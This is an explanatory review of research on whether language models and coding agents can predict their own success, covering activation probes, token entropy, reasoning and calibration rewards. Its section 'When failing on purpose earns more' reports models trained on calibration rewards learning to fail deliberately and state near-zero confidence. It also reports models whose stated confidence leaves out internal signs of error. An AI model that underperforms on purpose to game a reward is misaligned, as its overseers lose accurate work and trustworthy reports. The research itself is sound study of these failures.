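When an agent states 90% confidence that its work will succeed and the work fails, the model may have had no sign of the failure, or it may have had an internal signal of it that the stated confidence did not reflect. In the first case, the agent has to gather more information, for example by running a test. In the second, someone with access to the model's internals can try to read the signal directly.

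The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). A probe leaves the language model unchanged, whereas Kadavath and colleagues trained the model itself to produce P(IK).

### How a probe is built

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) built an "action-representation probe" for coding agents. They record the model's final-layer activations, a list of several thousand numbers, at the last token of each action, just before the action runs. They average these activations over all the actions in an attempt except the command that submits the work, and label the average 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

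With between 200 and about 1,000 attempts per kind of task, a classifier with thousands of weights could fit the training data by accident. The researchers therefore compress each average to 64 numbers that capture most of the variation between attempts, written u. A logistic classifier turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · u + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that successes tend to score high and failures low. Mammen and colleagues split the tasks into five groups, train on four and score the fifth, then rotate until every task has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Platt scaling, fitted on the training tasks only, converts the score to a probability. Because the average covers the whole attempt, this estimate comes after the attempt ends. The same calculation could run on an unfinished attempt, but they don't report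 how well that works.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The information could be a by-product of processing the task. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) point out in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* that testing whether the model uses the information would require changing the activations along the direction the probe found and measuring the effect on the agent's next edit.

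### Results for three coding models

Mammen and colleagues tested their probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Each model attempted each task once, with at most ten turns. They compared the probe with three other predictors, all fitted to outcomes in the same way:

- the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote;
- Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which uses 48 features of how those probabilities change during the attempt;
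- Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD), their own second method, which uses 28 features of how the activations move from step to step.

The table gives AUROC for each method, and ECE for the probe.

| Model and task | Success rate | Token probability | HTC | LTD | Probe | Probe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, shell | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.070 |
| Qwen-14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.055 |
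| Qwen-14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.028 |
| Qwen-7B, shell | 30.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.048 |
| Qwen-7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, shell | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek, SQL | 50.0% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek, Python | 35.6% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.040 |

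The probe ranked attempts best in eight of the nine cases. For Qwen-14B on SQL, its Brier score was 0.144, well below the 0.205 from always forecasting the base rate. For DeepSeek on shell tasks, its score was 0.167, barely better than the 0.174 from always forecasting the base rate.

The low ECEs mostly reflect the Platt scaling. DeepSeek's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 on Python, the lowest of all, but their AUROC was close to chance.

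Mammen and colleagues found that activations contain information that summaries of the token probabilities lack. They didn't ask the agents to state their confidence, so their results can't show whether the agents would have reported this information.

### Probes that read only the question

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compares a probe with the model's stated confidence on simpler tasks. The probe uses activations recorded at the last token of a question, before the model has written anything, and is simpler than a logistic classifier. The researchers average the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, subtract the average for the others, and score a new question by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

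They trained this probe on trivia and applied it unchanged to other questions, for six open models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared it with each model's stated confidence and with a classifier whose only input was a separate model's encoding of the question's text. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text of the question |
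|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training set) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, which suggests that much of the probe's signal there was also present in the wording of the question. On the next four sets, the probe was the best method in 22 of 24 cases, so it detected something about the model that the wording doesn't reveal. One of the two exceptions was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.91 and the probe 0.84, so a large model can evidently report some of what it computes.

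No method trained on trivia predicted success on the word problems. But probes trained and tested on the same set did reasonably well, so the activations may represent success at word problems in a different direction from success at recalling facts. An agent's task, like a word problem, usually takes several steps, so a probe trained on trivia would probably be poor at estimating in advance whether an agent will succeed.

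Part of the probe's advantage comes from training on graded answers, whereas the model stated its confidence without seeing any. The probe needed only 160 of them for a robust result. The same imbalance affects *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which compares a probe with the stated confidence of an 8B model built for forecasting. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Recalibration could correct that error without using activations, so a fair test of whether the activations hold extra information would compare AUROCs or recalibrate the stated confidence first.

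*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models compute information they don't report. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one probe predicted the model's accuracy and another predicted its stated confidence, but their directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). The model therefore seems to base its stated confidence on something other than its information about its accuracy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because activations are correlated with each other, which lets two probes with very different weights make similar predictions.

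### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models register errors they don't mention. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four linked steps, replaced the answer to an early step with a wrong one (for example, by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied), and had the model continue. A trained probe could distinguish the altered problems from the originals.

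| Model | Probe: is an earlier step wrong? | Best token-based signal | Same probe: will the error spoil the final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

Measured by AUROC, the probe detected the wrong steps almost perfectly, while the models' text gave hardly any sign of them. With reasoning off, no model expressed doubt on any of its 258 problems. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, which had similar error rates. They report no figures for this result, so it is clear how much better the probe did than the token-based signals, but not how much better it did than stated confidence.

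Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth to check whether it had just learned to spot odd-looking numbers. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type, even when the wrong answer was off by only one. Holding out whole problems changed the result by at most 0.003.

The last column suggests that detecting a wrong step is different from forecasting failure, but two features of the study weaken this evidence. The probe was trained only to detect errors, so one trained on final outcomes might predict them from the same activations. Goel and colleagues also counted a failure only if the model solved the original problem and missed the altered one. The models solved at most 31% of the originals, so the comparison group consisted largely of problems they got wrong even in their original form.

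Another experiment supports the distinction between containing information and using it. When the researchers made the models redo the altered step, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of the problems instead of 96% to 100%, but the models' accuracy didn't improve. The state that the probe detected therefore probably didn't cause the wrong answers.

### Token entropy

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. Token entropy is cheaper, since it needs only the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token v:

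H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is 0.69 if a model gives two tokens 50% each, and 0.13 if it gives one 97% and the other 3%. A user can average the entropy over the tokens in an answer, or take the highest value, and expect success when the result is low.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which is only loosely related to uncertainty about the task. A model may give similar probabilities to two wordings that mean the same thing, then name the wrong file with near certainty. For single answers, entropy can still be a better signal than stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that entropy separated right from wrong answers much better in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Training can make stated confidence the better of the two. Across 30 models, *When Linguistic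 and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak association between stated confidence and confidence computed from the model's output probabilities.

Token-based signals do worse over many steps. Average token probability, which is closely related to entropy, had AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.70 in the coding experiments. In the arithmetic chains, token uncertainty in the two Llama models was slightly *lower* when the planted error led to a wrong answer.

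### Does a probe read the task or the attempt?

Testing a probe on held-out tasks doesn't rule out that it only recognises hard tasks, because signs of difficulty carry over to new ones. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the problem as a formula:

AUROC over all attempts = λ × AUROC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUROC between tasks

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts were at the same task. With one attempt per task, λ is zero, and the AUROC depends only on comparisons between different tasks. Mammen and colleagues used this design, so even a probe with no information about how the attempt itself went could have reached their AUROC of 0.84.

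Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that uses the first four tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether it will answer a maths problem correctly. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, roughly chance, among attempts at the same problem. In a separate test on two small models, a baseline that used only the question and the identity of the answering model reached 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy, raised this to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

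*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* applies the within-task comparison to agents. Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. Probes on their activations after one to ten turns had average within-task AUROCs of 0.513 and 0.509, where chance is 0.5. The Laguna data rule out values of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

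The attempts came from Silva and colleagues, whose own probes did much better. These probes predicted, at any point in an attempt, whether the code in its current state would pass the tests. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to 0.50, so the signal wasn't an artifact of the classifier. But these AUROCs pool different tasks and stages of the work. The code always fails before the agent's first edit, so a probe could raise its score just by detecting whether the agent had made an edit. Comparing late activations across attempts at the same task would show how much of the signal concerns the attempt itself, but neither study reports this comparison.

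*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for early probes. The agents ran on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and either crafted items in a text game or shopped on a simulated website. Probes predicted failure from the first round, when a monitor using token probabilities and visible behaviour did barely better than chance. With a target of keeping 90% of the successes, stopping attempts that the probes expected to fail saved up to 60% of tokens.

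Those savings don't require information about the individual attempt, because giving up on hard tasks also saves tokens. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so their data could be used for Hathidara's same-task comparison. In replayed SWE-bench attempts, *Disentangling Task Difficulty* found that stopping early increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93.

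### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

The three coding models that Mammen and colleagues probed date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current agents. Only developers can probe closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. Evidence about how the signal changes with capability is mixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent signal in their largest model. But in *Disentangling Task Difficulty*, predictors that used visible behaviour instead of activations worked less well on stronger agents. Across 17 agents, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

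Like recalibration, a probe depends on new tasks resembling its training data. Mammen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and kind of task. When Silva and colleagues moved their correctness probes between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09, but both benchmarks consist of repository repairs and the agents used the same software. A harder test would be to train the probe on database queries, apply it unchanged to shell commands and report both AUROC and ECE.

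## Whether reasoning improves self-prediction

A model whose activations contain signs of failure that it doesn't report might better estimate whether it will succeed if it reasoned first. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, though some of the models below learned it by imitating another model's chains of thought.

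Claims that "reasoning" helps or hurts self-prediction may be about reasoning training, which changes the model's weights, or thinking time, which is how much text the same model writes before it answers. The reported effect may also reflect greater general capability, because a reasoning model is often newer and solves more tasks than the model it is compared with. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o changes all three at once, whereas turning reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 changes only thinking time.

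### How thinking could help or mislead

A model that considers several answers may notice reasons to doubt its first one. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, show this in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on a question whose answer is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. They cut off the model's chain of thought at many points and had it immediately give an answer and a confidence level. The answer was always Cleisthenes, but the model's confidence rose when it recalled that he had also created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

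One argument against this hope concerns the reward. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model states a confidence c with each answer. Its expected reward is P(correct), which doesn't depend on c, so a model that always claims 99% earns as much as one that states its true chances. Admitting ignorance is worse than guessing, since an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. (Developers can reward accurate confidence as well, as the next section describes.)

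Writing a long argument may also make a model more confident in its answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) calls this "hypothesis lock-in". The opening words of a chain of thought commit the model to an answer, and each later sentence is more likely to support that answer because it is generated from the text so far. Suppose a model begins with a 60% chance of being right and then writes three supporting points. If each point were independent evidence that doubled the odds, the chance would rise to 92%. But the chance is still 60% if the model would have written the same points in defence of a wrong answer.

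The paper's own experiment gives the idea little support. On 47 trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with about 128 tokens of reasoning to 0.015 with about 2,048, whereas the title suggests that more reasoning makes calibration worse. The paper also reports overconfidence above 0.25 at every reasoning budget. ECE can't be smaller than overconfidence, so at least one of these sets of figures must be wrong.

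### Confidence in a finished answer

In May 2025, Yoon and colleagues ran the broadest test with results that favour reasoning. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts, and the other four come from harder multiple-choice exams, half of them mathematical. Each model worked out an answer, considered how sure it was, and then chose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", so these are after-the-fact estimates.

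In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than its non-reasoning counterpart. The table shows one pair from each model family on the factual questions.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
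| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.572 → 0.757 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gains. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA and still had better-calibrated confidence. Reasoning mostly lowered confidence that had been far too high. It improved ranking only modestly, with a median AUROC gain of about 0.04 over all 36 comparisons. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier scores ranged from 0.241 to 0.289, while always forecasting the model's own success rate would have scored about 0.25.

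Qwen3 shows the largest gains. It should also be the best evidence, because it is the only pair that uses the same weights with thinking on and off, while the other pairs differ in training as well as thinking time. However, its figures with thinking on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on every dataset and measure. This is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which model the figures belong to.

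### What in the chain of thought helps

Further experiments by Yoon and colleagues separate the effects of training from those of thinking somewhat better. They cut each chain of thought at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence at each point. In most cases, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they saw more of the chain. The ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with none of the chain.

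They then edited the reasoning chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model give its answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, its accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%, but the quality of its confidence estimates varied widely.

| Chain of thought | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
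| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered more than reflecting on confidence. Hedging lowered the model's stated confidence to a more realistic level, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones without hedging. Yoon and colleagues attribute this better separation to the model using almost only two values, 65% and 95%. That can't be the whole explanation. AUROC gives ties half credit, so a coarser scale raises it only if the finer distinctions were wrong more often than right.

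With no chain of thought, R1-Distill-Qwen's estimates were worse than those of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had an AUROC of 0.769. Reasoning training alone therefore doesn't seem to have given the model better self-knowledge. It gave the model a way of thinking that produced better estimates when the model used it. (Qwen2.5-Instruct did write an ordinary chain of thought, and cutting off a reasoning model puts it in an unfamiliar position, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.)

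If the way reasoning models think improves self-prediction, ordinary models should benefit from copying it. Yoon and colleagues prompted three ordinary models with three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on other trivia questions. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784 for Qwen2.5, from 0.631 to 0.796 for GLM-4 and from 0.712 to 0.798 for EXAONE. ECE fell for all three, and accuracy changed little. This is good evidence that thinking helps even without reasoning training, but the size of the effect is uncertain because all three models started from lower AUROCs than in the main comparison. On NonambigQA, Qwen2.5's AUROC with the examples was 0.696, below the 0.720 it had achieved with the ordinary prompt.

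Yoon and colleagues made a reasoning model think for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of its finished chain of thought, but this didn't reliably improve calibration.

### Longer thinking about what experts believe

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (August 2025), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth reached a more negative conclusion. They varied the thinking budget of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens, which separates the effect of thinking time from that of training.

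The model had to say which confidence level experts had assigned to each of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reports mark findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, but the model saw the statements without these marks. In a second test, the model classified substances and other exposures by how strongly experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer believe they cause cancer.

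On the climate statements, the model's overconfidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer classifications, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

"Overconfidence" here means that the model rated the statements higher than the experts did, not that it overrated its own chance of success. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 labels right and chooses too high a level for the other 60. Lacombe and colleagues would call it overconfident, but it would be perfectly calibrated about itself if it gave each label a 40% chance of being right. They didn't ask the model how likely its labels were to be right, so their results can't show whether longer thinking made its calibration about itself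 worse.

The experiment shows that more thinking can push a judgement about evidence in one direction without making it more accurate, as the lock-in argument predicts. More thinking might have a similar effect on an agent's judgement of how good its patch is. With web search, the same model matched the experts' labels 88.3% of the time. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to information matters more than thinking time, but the IPCC prints the confidence level beside each statement, so the model may simply have found the answer online.

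### More expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often write "maybe" or "I'm not sure" in their chains of thought, which could help a reader predict failure. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (August 2026) examined 15,282 chains of thought and answers from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions about logic, mathematics, general knowledge and images, and GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours appeared in each response.

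Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 25% to 85% of the thinking models' responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models. Self-correction and testing of alternatives also became much more common. To relate each behaviour to correctness, Nyandwi and colleagues define its lift:

Lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

For expressed uncertainty, the lift was −14 points on text questions and −16 on questions with images. The paper treats this as evidence that doubt is of little use. For predicting failure, however, a negative lift is desirable, because doubt should be more common when the answer is wrong. A lift of −100 points would make doubt a perfect warning, but −14 is small. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly and expressed doubt on 30% of them, it would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.56.

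Even that weak signal may reflect how hard the question is rather than whether a particular attempt failed. Nyandwi and colleagues collected eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems and compared responses to the same problem. In the ordinary version, responses that expressed doubt were 9 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. The thinking version expressed doubt far more often, but its responses with and without doubt were equally accurate to within one percentage point.

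Self-correction was more informative. On the same problems, the thinking version was 27 points more accurate when it corrected itself than when it didn't. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, in which removing backtracking hurt the estimates most, while removing hedges improved their ranking. Rechecking the work seems to help more than expressing doubt about it.

Nyandwi and colleagues found that what they call "confidence calibration" was one of the behaviours most strongly associated with correctness. The judge assessed it by deciding whether a response's tone of certainty suited the strength of its argument, since the models stated no probabilities. Because the judge could see the correct answer, it probably tended to call a confident argument overconfident when the conclusion was wrong, which would make the label depend partly on correctness. The finding that thinking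 models showed this behaviour no more often than ordinary ones is therefore weaker evidence about calibration than it sounds.

Training on examples of reasoning is enough to make a model express more doubt, even without reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. OLMo-3-7B has an ordinary version and a thinking version built on the same base model. In checkpoints from before any reinforcement learning, the thinking version expressed uncertainty in 33% of responses, compared with 1% for the ordinary version.

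### Questions without an answer

Doubt in a chain of thought is also of little use if the final answer leaves it out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that the models shouldn't answer directly. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The model should point out that the weight is missing or ask for it.

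AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on unanswerable questions. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate, and they often invented the missing information. Their chains of thought expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers, which were still definite.

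Kirichenko and colleagues tested how each stage of training affects abstention, using the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Supervised training and training on human preferences generally increased abstention, except when a question lacked context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct results, reduced it. This is the most direct support here for the argument that such a reward discourages models from admitting ignorance.

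As the thinking budget of s1.1 rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model answered more questions correctly, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. R1 Distill followed the same trend, while o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so part of the problem is models' default behavior.

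Recognising that a question has no answer is different from predicting one's own success, because the drug question lacks a weight for every model, while the chance of success depends on the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the latter. This gap between what a model recognises and how it answers may still matter for agents, and it resembles the unreported information in the previous section.

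A reasoning model may be able to give a better confidence estimate when asked and still not express uncertainty unprompted, so AbstentionBench doesn't contradict the results of Yoon and colleagues, who asked explicitly for a confidence level. Even then, some of their reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence, and the researchers had to insert an opening sentence to make them do it.

### Reasoning in agents that repair code

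Reasoning did not improve self-prediction among agents on SWE-bench Verified. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues (December 2025), ten agents estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Four of them used reasoning: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with budgets of 4,096 tokens. The researchers expected these four to forecast better, because reasoning training might encourage them to correct their course. Instead, their overconfidence and discrimination were about the same as the other agents' or worse.

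Only some of these comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-5.1 ran with and without reasoning, and Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 apparently did too, with budgets of 4,096 and 0 tokens. o1 had no version without reasoning, so comparing it with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models. In the GPT-5.1 pair, only the agent without reasoning had become significantly better at ranking its attempts by likelihood of success by the time it submitted its work. A single pair is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, but it doesn't show the gains seen on trivia.

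Turning off reasoning may affect an agent less than it affects a model answering a question. An agent can still write text between its actions and try things out, and it can use the record of both in its next estimate of whether it will succeed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines how agents change with the effort setting, which controls how much they reason. It reports that disabling reasoning didn't reliably make agents cheaper to run, because they took more steps instead. Some of their reasoning had moved from the hidden chain of thought into their visible work.

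The same experiments, published in October 2026, varied the agents' effort setting while keeping the tasks and prompts fixed. At higher effort, agents often solved more tasks overall but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Higher effort also led them to check their own work more and to take shortcuts, such as looking up an existing answer. An agent's chance of success therefore depends on its effort setting, which a forecast should take into account.

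The comparison by Barkan and colleagues is complicated by the fact that turning on reasoning changed both GPT-5.1's attempts at the tasks and its forecasts, so the two versions were predicting the outcomes of different attempts. A cleaner test would record one set of attempts and have the same model estimate the chance of success for each, with several thinking budgets. Any change in AUROC would then come from reasoning about the forecast.

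### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things and asked the models to judge different things.

| Study | What differed | What the model judged | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Training and thinking time; thinking style alone in the prompting test | Whether its finished answer was correct | Better calibration, slightly better ranking |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Thinking time | How confident experts were | Higher ratings than the experts gave |
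| Nyandwi and colleagues | Mostly training and thinking time together | Nothing explicitly; a judge labelled its text | More doubt, with little predictive value |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Training and thinking time, together and separately | Whether to answer at all | Fewer abstentions |
| Barkan and colleagues | Thinking time in up to three pairs | Whether a code repair would succeed | No improvement |

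The tasks themselves probably explain much of the difference between trivia and code. A model choosing between Cleisthenes and Pericles on a trivia question can rely only on memory, and comparing the two candidates uses the same knowledge that determines whether its answer is right. Thinking longer about a patch may not reveal a requirement that appears only in hidden tests, but reading another file or running the code might.

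When a model is asked for its estimate also matters. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in their experiment on short programs, so it doesn't test whether reasoning improves advance forecasts. Their closest evidence comes from estimates made after the first tool call on SWE-bench, where reasoning models had no advantage either.

General capability doesn't explain any of these results well. Abstention hardly changed between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. On SWE-bench, agents that solved more tasks were typically no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. However, size may affect how much a model gains from reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones grew with the number of parameters. They measured this on questions, and testing for a similar trend in agents would require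 comparing models of several sizes with reasoning switched on and off.

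## Training agents to predict their own outcomes

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for correct results, regardless of its stated confidence. Researchers have added a reward for accurate confidence, first for models that answer questions and more recently for agents. This reward has to be highest, on average, when the model gives its honest estimate. It also has to avoid giving the model an incentive to fail, which is harder.

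### Rewards that favour honest estimates

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so honest estimates get the best expected score. For a stated confidence c and an outcome Y (1 or 0), it becomes a reward when written as 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p. At p = 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.35. The developer doesn't need to know p, because the outcomes of many attempts average out to p.

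Other rewards that look just as sensible can fail this test. With the reward 1 − |c − Y|, a model with a 20% chance of success receives 0.68 on average if it states 0.2 and 0.80 if it states 0. This reward therefore pushes estimates towards 0 or 1.

Proper rules also differ in which mistakes they penalise most. Under the Brier reward, stating 0.9 when the chance is 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.49 compared with stating the true chance, and stating 0.2 when the chance is 0.9 lowers it by the same amount. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested a rule that gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This logarithmic rule is also proper, but the overconfident mistake lowers the expected reward by 0.96, while the underconfident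 one still lowers it by 0.49. Across several such rules, models trained under heavier penalties for overconfidence tended to state lower confidence. On the easy problems in one mathematics set, accuracy was 33% under the logarithmic rule, compared with 53% when the reward depended only on correctness.

### When failing on purpose earns more

The argument for honesty assumes that p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is fixed, but a model that chooses its own answer can change p. The expected Brier reward for an honest estimate is 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when success or failure is certain. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly earns 0.76 on average if it tries and states 60%, but it earns 1 if it writes nonsense and states 0%.

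When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Brier reward alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. The logarithmic score had the same effect. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) also uses a logarithmic score to train confidence in answers to factual questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that rewarding calibration alone can lower accuracy, particularly in larger models.

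Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a reward for correctness:

reward = Y − (c − Y)²

The expected reward is p² − (c − p)². An honest model, which sets c = p, earns p². This rises with p, so the model always gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this when combined with correctness in the same way. A model with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.19 on average if it tried to answer correctly and reported its confidence honestly. It could avoid that loss by giving a wrong answer with confidence near 0. Trying to answer correctly is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 65%.

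The weight on the confidence term matters for the same reason. If a developer doubles it, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Tan and colleagues trained a model with this doubled weight on questions from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the original RLCR weight, accuracy stayed within about a point of the correctness-only result. The doubled weight did no visible harm on another set of mathematics problems, so models don't always learn the bad behaviour it rewards.

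### What RLCR achieved on questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level, in that order. The researchers also tested it on six sets of questions about trivia, science, common sense and mathematics that it hadn't been trained on.

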